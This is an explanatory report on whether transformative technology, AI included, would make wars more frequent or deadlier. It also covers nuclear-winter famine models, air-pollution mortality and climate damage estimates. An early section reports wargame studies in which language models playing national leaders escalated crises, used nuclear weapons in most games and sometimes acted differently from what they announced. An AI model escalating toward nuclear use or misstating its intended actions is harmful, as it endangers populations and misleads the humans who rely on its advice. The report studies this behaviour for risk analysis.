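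AI could leave states better or worse informed about each other. Rendall and colleagues expect trouble because AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so both sides might believe they were ahead. But they also note that AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the biases and emotions that distort human decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a rival's data centre and report only whether it was obeying an agreement, without revealing secrets.

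Better monitoring would also reduce the temptation to seek a sudden advantage. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a paper he wrote with Alexandre Debs on power shifts that come from military investment. If rivals can see such an investment, their threat to attack before it takes effect deters the state from making it, and peace holds. Preventive war then requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. This result covers only part of the AI problem, because power can also shift through economic growth. Debs and Monteiro accept that large, fast shifts of this kind can lead to war. They have been rare, but a transformative technology could make them more common. Better monitoring also carries a risk, because some of the sensors that would reveal a secret weapons programme would also reveal the submarines that states rely on for nuclear deterrence.

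### What happens when language models run a crisis?

Researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, handle simulated crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

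In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

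| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it at least threatened a strategic strike | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, though it had already chosen extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions available. Deadlines seemed to matter greatly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different stories, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. In one game, Claude played a declining power that had lost ground. It announced a minor nuclear display and then threatened a strategic strike, giving its decline as a reason.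 This looks much like the logic of preventive war, but the model may have been repeating an argument found in many books about war.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models about 151 written scenarios, with different countries in the leading role. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but every model chose to use them in less than 2%. Models chose one of these two options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

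Neither study gives a rate that an analyst could apply to real wars. Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most games, while the models Jensen and colleagues tested almost never chose to. The two studies used different models and different tests. Payne counted whole games in which a crisis could build over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to multiple-choice questions and had no human answers to the same questions for comparison. A model's answers may also reflect training text about how a similar war turned out. One scenario in *The Prompt War* (2025) closely resembles Iraq in 2003, with more than 200,000 troops massed near a country under sanctions that may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction.

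Real leaders also risk their own lives and countries, and they can call allies, ask for more information or delay. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the simulations are mainly evidence about how AI advice might influence those humans. They give good reason to distrust a single answer from an AI adviser, but they don't show whether leaders with such advisers would go to war more often than leaders without them.

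### From arguments to a multiplier

An analyst can include these effects in an estimate by multiplying the ordinary hazard rate, h, by a number M. If M is 2, wars start twice as often. Treating war as a matter of chance is reasonable even though leaders choose it. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that the uncertainty behind the bargaining model makes the start of any particular war like the toss of a coin.

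A probability P of at least one war over some period becomes

**P′ = 1 − (1 − P)^M**

An analyst could choose M by giving each influence a factor and multiplying the factors. The factors below are invented, but the arguments above could support any of them.

| Influence | Hopeful | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival's sudden rise | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Knowledge of the other side's strength and plans | 0.7 | 1.3 |
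| Cost of war relative to what is in dispute | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Balance of attack and defence, including nuclear forces | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| All four multiplied | 0.45 | 5.1 |

Applying these multipliers to the 16% chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War within 30 years gives a range of about 8% to 59%. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the influences act independently, which they probably don't. For example, a rival's rise is more frightening when attackers have the advantage. Civil wars have different causes and would need their own multiplier.

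M may also change over time. Suppose that the hazard rate is four times its usual level for five years, while states race for the technology, and half its usual level for the next 25, because monitoring improves or one side clearly leads. The average multiplier is then only 1.08, and the 30-year chance of war rises from 16% to 17%. But most of the risk falls in the first five years, so arms control that starts in year six would come too late to reduce it.

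Historical evidence is little help in choosing M. To test whether expected shifts in power cause wars, researchers need to know what leaders expected, and *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes that this is hard to measure. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a sudden change in military technology, and scholars still dispute whether large wars became rarer after their arrival.

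Even after a transformative technology arrived, its effect on the rate of war would take a long time to detect. At the historical rate, about five wars between states begin in a decade. Ten or more would be good evidence that the rate had risen, since an unchanged rate would produce that many only about 4% of the time. But if the technology had doubled the rate, there would still be a 40% chance of seeing fewer than ten. Wars on the scale of the Second World War occur about once every 170 years at the historical rate, so a doubling in their frequency could go unnoticed for centuries.

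## Would transformative technology make wars deadlier?

Technology can also change how many people a war kills once it has started. The toll depends on how many people the available weapons could kill, how much of that capacity the fighters use and against whom, and whether the survivors get food and medical care. A simple formula keeps these apart:

**Deaths = K × u × (1 + r)**

K is the number of people the weapons could kill directly if their owners aimed all of them at populated places, u is the share of K that they do kill, and r is the number of indirect deaths per direct death. In the worst nuclear war that climate researchers commonly model, 4,400 warheads strike cities and kill 360 million people by blast alone, so K is at least that large. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, so u was below 0.1%.

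### Capacity that nobody used

Those 4,400 warheads, of 100 kilotons each, would release as much energy as 440 million tonnes of TNT. Allied aircraft dropped roughly 3 million tonnes of bombs during the Second World War. Although destructive capacity has risen enormously since then, war now kills a much smaller share of the world's people. It killed about 1 in 11,000 in 2025, assuming two indirect deaths for each violent one, compared with about 1 in 190 each year during the Second World War.

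New weapons therefore don't raise the usual toll of war just by existing. The historical record is much weaker evidence about the largest wars. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war with more than 10 million deaths had been 0.25% since 1945, roughly what the median expert expects for the next two decades, the world would still have had an 82% chance of getting through 80 years without one.

### Drones and AI-assisted targeting

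Drones mainly change how fighters use force. An operator with a cheap drone can chase a single car, while an artillery crew could hit it only by shelling the area around it. The best measurements of the effect on civilians come from United Nations human rights monitors in Ukraine. They verify casualties case by case, so they miss some, especially in occupied territory.

| Civilians in Ukraine | 2024 | 2025 |
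|---|---|---|
| Killed by short-range drones | 226 | 577 |
| Killed by other weapons | 1,862 | 1,937 |
| Injured by short-range drones | 1,528 | 3,288 |
| Injured by other weapons | 7,610 | 8,854 |

Short-range drones account for about four-fifths of the rise in deaths. If they had only replaced shells, deaths from other weapons should have fallen, but those deaths rose slightly. The second and fourth rows also include long-range drones, so the table understates drones' contribution.

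Most figures for military casualties are unverified claims. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament who works on defence, told the *New York Times* in early 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that drones raised the total, because without them artillery might have killed many of the same soldiers.

The evidence on AI-assisted targeting is weaker still. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that commanders had allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts consult. The household survey of deaths in Gaza can't show which people software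 helped to target. If the officers' account is true, software lengthened the list of targets, but commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept for each one, so a stricter limit would have lowered the toll even with the same software.

### From warheads to famine

Nuclear war is the extreme case that researchers have modelled best. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, traces the chain of effects. Heat and blast start fires, which can merge into a firestorm if there is enough fuel and the weather allows it. The firestorm's rising air carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years, spread around the world and block sunlight. The land then cools, rainfall drops and harvests fail in countries that took no part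 in the war.

Xia and colleagues (2022) quantified the later links. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) describes their study as a comprehensive model of the food system. They assumed six amounts of soot and modeled the effects on climate, crops and fisheries. The first five rows below are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, in which China is also attacked.

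| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons | Killed by blast | Without food after two years | Famine deaths per blast death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 9 |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 18 |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 15 |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 16 |
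| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 15 |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 15 |

The last column counts everyone without food as dead. Even with some allowance for that, the ratio of indirect to direct deaths is far above the roughly two to one that seems reasonable for ordinary wars.

With 5 million tonnes of soot, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C and world crop calories fall by 7% over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes, it cools by up to 14.8°C and crop calories fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Even a 7% fall would be unusual, since Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026) found in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* that worldwide falls of more than 5% have been rare since 1961. According to ScienceBlog, Shi and colleagues (2025) modelled maize alone and found losses of 7% and 80% in the same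 two cases, with up to 7% more from the ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer lets through. The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because many studies in this small field rely on the same climate simulations.

To estimate how many people would die for a given harvest, Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food and eat all their stocks in the first year. People then eat half of the grain that livestock would have eaten. Each country gives as many people as it can 1,911 calories a day, enough to live on, and gives everyone else nothing. They used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion and did not subtract people the blasts had killed.

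In the smallest war, the halt in trade accounts for the whole famine. The world has 13.5% more food for people than in 2010, because they are eating animal feed. The 255 million go hungry because they live in countries that can no longer import enough. Xia and colleagues also found that if people ate all the feed grain, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, but not with 150 million tonnes.

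The number of warheads used in a war is a poor predictor of how much soot it produces. In the largest India–Pakistan war, each 100-kiloton weapon lofts about 94,000 tonnes of soot, compared with about 34,000 in the war with Russia. The National Academies' committee also thought that past studies had often assumed too many weapons. It proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and judged that a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. At 34,000 tonnes each, 2,000 warheads would loft 68 million tonnes. Interpolating between the last two rows of the table gives about 3 billion people without food. The figure should be lower if many of the warheads hit missile silos and bases rather than cities.

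### Would the soot rise high enough?

The main scientific dispute is about the fires. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a war like the one in the first row of the table, starting from the fireballs. The simulated fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 km, where rain removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the team instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 km, they got roughly the climate effects that earlier studies had reported. The two sides therefore largely agree about how soot would affect the climate if it rose that high.

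Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and other critics objected that the simulation had too little fuel in the city, too strong a wind and too short a run, and that it left out the heat that clouds release as they form. In their 2019 *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, the Los Alamos team reported further runs with different amounts of fuel and defended the wind speed and the length of the run, but conceded that the heat from clouds needs more research. They also agreed that their fire was not a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete. Even if correct, that argument doesn't apply to cities with more to burn or to weapons several times as powerful.

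*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) found that cooling after a regional nuclear war depends heavily on how much fuel burns. If the fires burn 10 kg of material per square metre, the soot soon falls out and the world doesn't cool. If they burn 160 kg per square metre in 100 simultaneous fires similar to past urban firestorms, soot reaches the stratosphere and the surface cools. The simulated cooling lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work, which would make any famine considerably shorter.

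Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university and civilian scientists mostly find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, since a war that ruins the attacker's own harvests makes a first strike less credible. That is a reason to want their work replicated, but Jehn notes that outsiders can't easily get the Los Alamos data and code. The laboratories' interest is not evidence about how much fuel there is in cities such as Lahore. Critics have also accused Robock's group of making pessimistic assumptions, and few others have repeated its simulations.

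The National Academies' committee ran no models of its own and mostly declined to say which studies were more credible. It found the most uncertainty at the two ends of the chain that matter most here, the fires and the human response, and asked for a coordinated comparison of models. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. For now, an estimate has to give weight to both views, because it seems wrong either to treat the famine as certain or to leave it out.

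### Trade, stored food and food without sunlight

Xia and colleagues left out most of the steps people might take to survive. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) took the worst case, 150 million tonnes of soot, and calculated how many people the world could feed in the worst month if governments did more. Most of the team work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes research on emergency foods. Each row below adds to the measures in the rows above, and the last two columns apply the results to a world of 8 billion people.

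| Measures | Fed without trade | Fed with trade | Unfed without trade | Unfed with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – | 6.8 billion | – |
| Less waste; some feed and biofuel crops go to people | 29% | 52% | 5.7 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Rationing of stored food, and people before animals | 51% | 69% | 3.9 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% | 2.6 billion | None |

Resilient foods need little sunlight or warmth. The team modelled hardier crops, seaweed, sugar from wood, protein from microbes that feed on natural gas, and 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, an area equal to about an eighth of the world's cropland. These foods add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 with it, because trade lets the places that can produce them supply the rest.

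The final row is an upper bound. The calculation leaves out bombed factories, frozen water pipes, missing fertiliser and fighting over food, and it assumes that governments spend $30 million to $300 million on preparation. Hardier varieties alone would do little. Shi, the maize study's lead author, told PreventionWeb that switching to them could raise crop output by 10%. If that applies to a harvest already down by 80%, output would rise from 20% of normal to 22%.

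Trade might well collapse when countries needed it most. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, used a network model and found that many countries would lose 50% to 100% of their food imports after a severe loss of sunlight. Governments restricted exports over a far smaller shortage in the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008. Hochman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of nuclear war*, estimated that the smallest war would reduce food supplies by only a few per cent if trade continued and by several times as much if it broke down.

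Stored food gives countries time to build the new industries, but stocks vary widely between countries. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a disaster that ends all outdoor farming and fishing, and uses the United States as its test case because it has unusually large stocks for its population and a varied industry. Poor countries that import their food have neither. Transformative growth could help, since a world with far more energy and factories could make more food without sunlight, but it would help least in countries that had not shared in the growth.

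### Biological and autonomous weapons

Biological weapons could raise the upper limit on deaths because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attack ends. A disease that killed the same share of people as the 1918 influenza, roughly 5%, would kill about 400 million today. It would also threaten the attacker's own population, which deters most governments but might not deter a group that wanted mass death. No recorded attack has come close to this size, so any estimate of the probability relies on judgement.

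Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. They could remove limits that have kept militaries from using more of their destructive capacity, such as the number of trained soldiers and the reluctance of some soldiers to shoot civilians. The effect would depend on production, countermeasures and the orders people give. Nobody has a casualty model for these weapons comparable to those for nuclear weapons.

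### Putting severity into the estimate

| What technology changes | Where it enters | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive capacity | The cap on the largest war | Raising it from 100 million battle deaths to 1.8 billion quadruples the average war |
| How much of it fighters use | The exponent of the tail, α | At 1.60, 25% of wars that reach a given size grow to ten times that size; at 1.46, 35% do |
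| Food and care for survivors | Indirect deaths per direct death, r | About 2 in ordinary wars, and about 9 to 18 after a nuclear war without trade or much adaptation |

The ratio r can't be the same for every war. If a nuclear war kills 100 million people directly, the total is 300 million with r at 2 and 1.6 billion with r at 15. A higher ratio also lowers the cap on direct deaths. With r at 15, a war that killed a little over 500 million people directly would kill everyone once indirect deaths were included. The power law counts only battle deaths, so an analyst has to add civilians killed directly by the fighting before applying r.

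Technology could also lower the toll, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine. Holcomb and colleagues calculated in 2006 that about 19% of American soldiers hit in combat died in the Second World War, compared with about 9% in Iraq and Afghanistan. If the same number are hit, that halves the deaths. But the gain depends on getting the wounded out quickly, and drones over the front make that dangerous.

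More accurate weapons could let armies use less force. The radius of a blast grows with the cube root of its energy, so a warhead that lands twice as close to a buried bunker needs only an eighth of the yield to destroy it, and would start smaller fires. But the Ukrainian figures show that an accurate weapon spares civilians only if its operator wants it to. Cheaper weapons can also cancel the benefit by making strikes more frequent. If each strike kills half as many bystanders but armies launch three times as many strikes, bystander deaths rise by half. Better warning helps more reliably, since it gives people time to reach shelter and governments time to ration food before stocks run down.

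How much these gains would reduce expected battle deaths depends on the cap. Suppose that medicine, warning and precision together halved the deaths in every war with fewer than 100 million battle deaths and had no effect on larger wars. Expected battle deaths would then fall by half if the cap were 100 million, but by only about 6% if it were 8 billion.

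## How much welfare does environmental damage cost on present trends?

In an ordinary year, air pollution kills far more people than war does. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) estimates that it caused 7.9 million deaths in 2023, about one in eight worldwide. War killed roughly 730,000 people in 2025, even counting two indirect deaths for each violent one. Air pollution accounted for 232 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and the recorded violent deaths in war for nearly 10 million lost years of life.

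| Pollutant | Deaths in 2023 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles outdoors | 4.9 million | 3.9 to 6.1 million |
| Smoke from household fuels | 2.8 million | 2.1 to 3.7 million |
| Ozone | 0.47 million | 0.11 to 0.80 million |
| All air pollution | 7.9 million | 6.4 to 9.4 million |

The first three rows add up to more than the total because some people would have survived if either of two pollutants had been absent, and their deaths appear in both rows. Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, small enough to pass through the lungs into the blood. Most of the people they kill die of heart disease, stroke or lung disease.

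### From exposure to deaths

No doctor can tell whether pollution caused a particular heart attack. The Global Burden of Disease study, which supplies the institute's figures, therefore models the deaths. As Our World in Data's *Deaths from air pollution* (2026) describes, the model combines people's exposure with estimates of how much that exposure raises their risk of each disease. An exposure-response curve gives the relative risk R, which is the risk of dying from a disease at the actual level of pollution divided by the risk in very clean air. The share of deaths that pollution accounts for is then

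**Attributable share = (R − 1)/R**

If pollution raises the risk of fatal heart disease by a third, R is 1.33 and the share of those deaths attributed to pollution is 25%. This is the worldwide figure for the most common kind of heart disease. In a city where 4,000 people die of it each year, researchers would attribute 1,000 of those deaths to pollution. They repeat the calculation for each disease, age group and country.

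The curves tend to be steep at low concentrations and flatter at high ones, so a partial clean-up can save fewer lives than its size suggests. Suppose R is 1.6 at 100 micrograms of particles per cubic metre, 1.4 at 35 and 1.0 at 5, in a city that would have 1,000 deaths a year in clean air. Cutting pollution from 100 to 35 would save 200 lives a year, while the smaller cut from 35 to 5 would save 400.

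The model treats all fine particles as equally harmful by weight, though desert dust may be less toxic than soot. This matters in places such as Qatar, which has the highest exposure of any country, partly because of dust. The list of diseases also changes, and the latest estimate includes dementia for the first time, with 626,000 deaths (range 75,000 to 1.8 million).

A United Nations assessment from September 2026 links 6.4 million deaths in 2025 to outdoor pollution from human activity and 2 million to household smoke. Its outdoor figure is about a million higher than the institute's, even though it excludes natural dust, and its household figure is lower. The totals are closer, at 8.4 million for the UN and 7.9 million for the institute, so an analyst can rely more on the rough size of the burden than on its division between sources.

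The chance that a person of a given age dies from air pollution fell by 21% between 2013 and 2023. If it kept falling at that rate, it would almost halve by 2050, but the number of people over 65 should roughly double, so total deaths would stay about the same. Even that may be optimistic, because the improvement came from households that stopped cooking with wood and coal, while death rates from outdoor particles and ozone rose. The World Bank's *Accelerating Access to Clean Air for a Livable Planet* projects that harm from outdoor air pollution will worsen under business as usual.

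### What the deaths cost in money

The World Bank estimates that outdoor particle pollution costs 4.7% to 6.5% of world GDP. Its announcement, *Cleaner air is within reach by 2040* (2025), puts the cost at nearly 5% of GDP and the deaths at 5.7 million a year. An earlier World Bank estimate for 2019 was $8.1 trillion, or 6.1% of GDP, with 6.4 million deaths.

That is about $1.3 million per death, even with the cost of illness included. This is far below the American $10 million because most of the deaths occur in poorer countries. At $10 million each, the same deaths would cost $64 trillion, or nearly half of world GDP. Valuing each of the 232 million DALYs at six years of average world consumption, the American ratio from earlier, gives a loss of about 17% of world consumption, wherever the victims live. The World Bank's 5% is therefore a low estimate if a year of life matters equally everywhere.

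Governments could avoid much of this loss. A United Nations assessment of 25 measures against pollution and warming projected yearly benefits of 2.8% of world GDP by 2035 and 4.5% by 2050, according to Channel 8's *UN Report Links Clean Air Action to Economic Gains*.

### The damage function in DICE

Climate change has so far killed fewer people than air pollution, but the harm it does is growing. Most economic estimates rely on a damage function, a formula that turns warming into lost output, health or lives. The best known is in DICE, an integrated assessment model that the economist William Nordhaus began building around 1990. He had little evidence to work with at the time, and his first figure, a loss of 1% to 2% of GDP at 3°C of warming, was by his own account an "informed hunch", according to The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs*.

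Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, make damage proportional to the square of warming since 1765:

**Share of output lost = 0.00344 × T²**

The loss is 0.00344 × 4, or 1.4% of output, at 2°C of warming and 0.00344 × 9, or 3.1%, at 3°C. The third degree therefore adds 1.7 percentage points to the loss, more than the first two combined. On current policies, the model projects 3.6°C of warming and a loss of 4.4% in 2100.

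The coefficient comes from adding three estimates of the loss at 3°C. A survey of published studies supplies 1.6%, and a study of tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, adds 1%. Barrage and Nordhaus add 0.5% by judgement for harms that nobody has measured well. The surveyed studies generally omit biodiversity loss, extreme weather and social unrest. The formula does not account for the speed of warming, and Barrage and Nordhaus advise against using it above 4°C. When they use a damage function from another review of the literature instead, the loss at 3°C is 9%, which implies 4% at 2°C.

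The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Modellers calculate it by running a model twice, the second time with slightly higher emissions, and adding up the discounted difference in consumption. DICE gives $66 a tonne for 2020 with the main damage function and $124 with the higher one.

### Adding up the damage by sector

Other researchers estimate the harm to each sector separately. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, covered four sectors and ran their model 10,000 times with different inputs. Their average estimate is $185 per tonne of CO2, with a range of $44 to $413.

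| Sector | Cost per tonne | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from heat and cold | $90 | $39 to $165 |
| Farming | $84 | Gain of $23 to loss of $263 |
| Energy for buildings | $9 | $4 to $15 |
| Sea-level rise | $2 | $0 to $4 |

Farming could gain from the extra carbon dioxide and from warming in cold regions. The model estimates small losses from sea-level rise partly because it assumes that every stretch of coast gets the cheapest response, whether a sea wall or a retreat inland, though governments may not plan so well.

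The model estimates deaths from warming by multiplying the degrees of warming, the number of deaths that would occur anyway, and the percentage by which each degree raises that number. If a region has a million deaths a year and each degree adds 1%, then 2°C of warming kills 20,000 people a year. The model values lives in proportion to local income, so if incomes in the region are a tenth of American incomes, each death counts for about $1 million and the total is $20 billion a year.

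Most of the difference between $66 and $185 comes from discounting rather than from estimates of damage. With a constant discount rate of 2%, close to the one Rennert and colleagues prefer, DICE gives $176.

### How many people will heat kill?

Nobody can count the deaths from climate change directly, because warming prevents some deaths from cold while causing others from heat, and death certificates often don't mention heat or cold. *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* uses death records from regions of 40 countries to estimate how mortality varies with temperature. Mortality rises at both extremes, but it rises less in richer places and in places accustomed to those temperatures.

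The Climate Impact Lab projects 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100 if emissions stay high. In a world of 10 billion people, that would be about 7 million deaths a year, nearly as many as air pollution causes now. Without further adaptation, such as air conditioning, the rate would be 104 per 100,000. The group values the cost of that adaptation as equivalent to another 11 deaths per 100,000.

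Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, added temperature-related deaths to an earlier version of DICE and calculated the deaths caused by each tonne of carbon dioxide. The central estimate is one death for every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020, about the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans. At that rate, one year of global emissions, roughly 40 billion tonnes, would kill about 9 million people over the rest of the century. The range is wide, and at its lower end an extra tonne would save lives on balance.

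Most of the projected deaths come late in the century. Bressler projected 83 million in total by 2100, according to SciTechDaily, on a path that reaches 2.1°C in 2050 and 4.1°C in 2100. Health Policy Watch's *Climate change could become leading global risk factor for health* gives 4.6 million a year by the end of the century. If the yearly toll grows by a constant percentage, the total and the final yearly toll imply about 300,000 deaths in 2050. Bressler's path is warmer than the 3.6°C that the newer DICE projects.

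When these estimates are given in dollars, it is hard to see how much they depend on the value placed on a life. At $10 million per death and with no discounting, the deaths implied by Bressler's rate would alone cost $2,260 a tonne, 25 times the $90 that Rennert and colleagues found. They use a different study of mortality, but they also discount later deaths and place a much lower value on deaths in poor countries.

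### Estimates from the whole economy

A third group of economists looks for a statistical link between temperature and GDP rather than estimating damage sector by sector. Until recently, most of their studies compared countries. If Kenya has an unusually hot year and its growth slows relative to other countries, the difference is evidence of damage from heat. These studies usually imply that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers output by 1% to 3%.

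Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, studied instead how unusually high global average temperatures, oceans included, affect the world economy. In the January 2026 draft of the paper, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published that year, a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world GDP by more than 20%, and the social cost of carbon exceeds $1,200 a tonne, with a range of $399 to $2,015.

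They removed the long-run trend from world temperature, which left natural swings from causes such as volcanoes and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. They then tracked output in the years after each swing. Across 173 countries since 1960, a swing scaled up to 1°C lowers world GDP per person by 14% after six years, with a range of 6% to 22%. The extra warmth fades to about half a degree, so a permanent 1°C rise must do more harm. For example, if output averaged 10% below trend over several years while temperature averaged half a degree above trend, the loss would be 20% per degree. The same calculation gives 22% with their data and 34% with a longer record for 43 countries.

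The two statistical methods give different estimates because comparisons between countries cancel out anything that affects all of them at once. Suppose a hot year for the planet lowers output by 5% everywhere, and a country's own heat lowers its output by another 1%. A comparison between countries would detect only the 1%. When Bilal and Känzig applied their method to local temperature, they got a loss of 3% per degree and a social cost of carbon of $149. They argue that drought, storms and heavy rain depend on the state of the oceans and atmosphere as a whole, and estimate that extreme weather explains about half of the effect of global temperature.

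| Source | Basis | Output lost | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | Survey of studies, with additions | 3.1% at 3°C | $66 |
| Barrage and Nordhaus, 2% discount rate | Same | 3.1% at 3°C | $176 |
| Rennert and colleagues | Four sectors | Not given | $185 |
| Bilal and Känzig, local temperature | Country statistics | 3% per degree | $149 |
| Bilal and Känzig, world temperature | World statistics | Over 20% per degree | Over $1,200 |

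Discounting can't explain the last row, since Bilal and Känzig discount future wellbeing at 2% a year and Rennert and colleagues at only 0.2%.

The sector estimates are probably too low, because they cover only four kinds of harm and omit lost labour productivity, conflict, migration and ecosystems. The world-temperature estimate includes every channel, but also the effects of anything else that coincided with warm years. Sixty years of data contain only sixty values of world temperature, however many countries are in the sample. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, oil prices and interest rates and found little change, but they could not control for everything. They also have to assume that small, temporary swings in temperature show the effect of a large, lasting change to which people can adapt.

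Bilal and Känzig's result implies that world GDP per person would now be more than 20% higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. The estimate has changed since their November 2024 draft, which put the loss at 12% per degree, though its social cost of carbon was slightly higher, at $1,367. It seems wrong either to treat the new figure as the best estimate or to ignore it. For a world that reaches 3°C in 2100, Bilal and Känzig project a GDP loss of 53%. Someone who gives that projection a weight of only 10% and DICE's 3.1% the other 90% should expect a loss of about 8%.

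### Does warming lower output or its growth?

An assumption about how long the damage lasts can also produce large estimated losses. Suppose a degree of warming makes an economy 1% less productive. If this is a level effect, output stays 1% below its old path for as long as the warming lasts. If it is a growth effect, the economy falls another 1% behind every year, and after 50 years it is almost 40% smaller than it would have been.

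A level effect fits damage that a normal year reverses, such as a poor harvest. For a growth effect, heat would have to slow something that accumulates, such as investment, schooling or new technology. In 2015 Burke, Hsiang and Miguel allowed for growth effects and projected that unchecked warming would lower world income by 23% in 2100. Nath and colleagues later tested how long the effects last and found a loss of 2% to 3% from a permanent 1°C rise in temperature. Bilal and Känzig, who use that work as a benchmark, assume long-lasting level effects, so their high figure doesn't depend on permanently slower growth.

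### A retracted estimate

In an April 2024 study in *Nature*, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz tried to measure how long the economic damage from climate change lasts. They used data from regions smaller than countries and included rainfall and daily extremes as well as average temperature. They projected that world income would be 19% lower by mid-century than without further climate change. Their institute, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, put the damage at $38 trillion a year, with a likely range of $19 trillion to $59 trillion. A network of central banks then used the results in its climate scenarios, as the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* describes.

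Part of the problem was the data for Uzbekistan, where regional incomes for 1995 to 1999 were converted at market exchange rates instead of being adjusted for local prices. Figures from 2000 onward came from another source, so incomes appeared to jump. Regression usually minimises squared errors, so an anomaly ten times the normal size counts a hundred times as much. When critics removed Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, according to Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll*.

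Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, separately objected that the study treated neighbouring regions as independent evidence. If ten regions' economies always grow and shrink together, they provide only as much information as one, and counting them as ten makes the margin of error about three times too small.

Kotz and colleagues corrected the data, dropped growth rates that spanned two sources, added a control for changing economic trends and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 km. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), their estimate of the mid-century loss became 17%, and its likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, so the team retracted the paper in December 2025 and planned to resubmit it.

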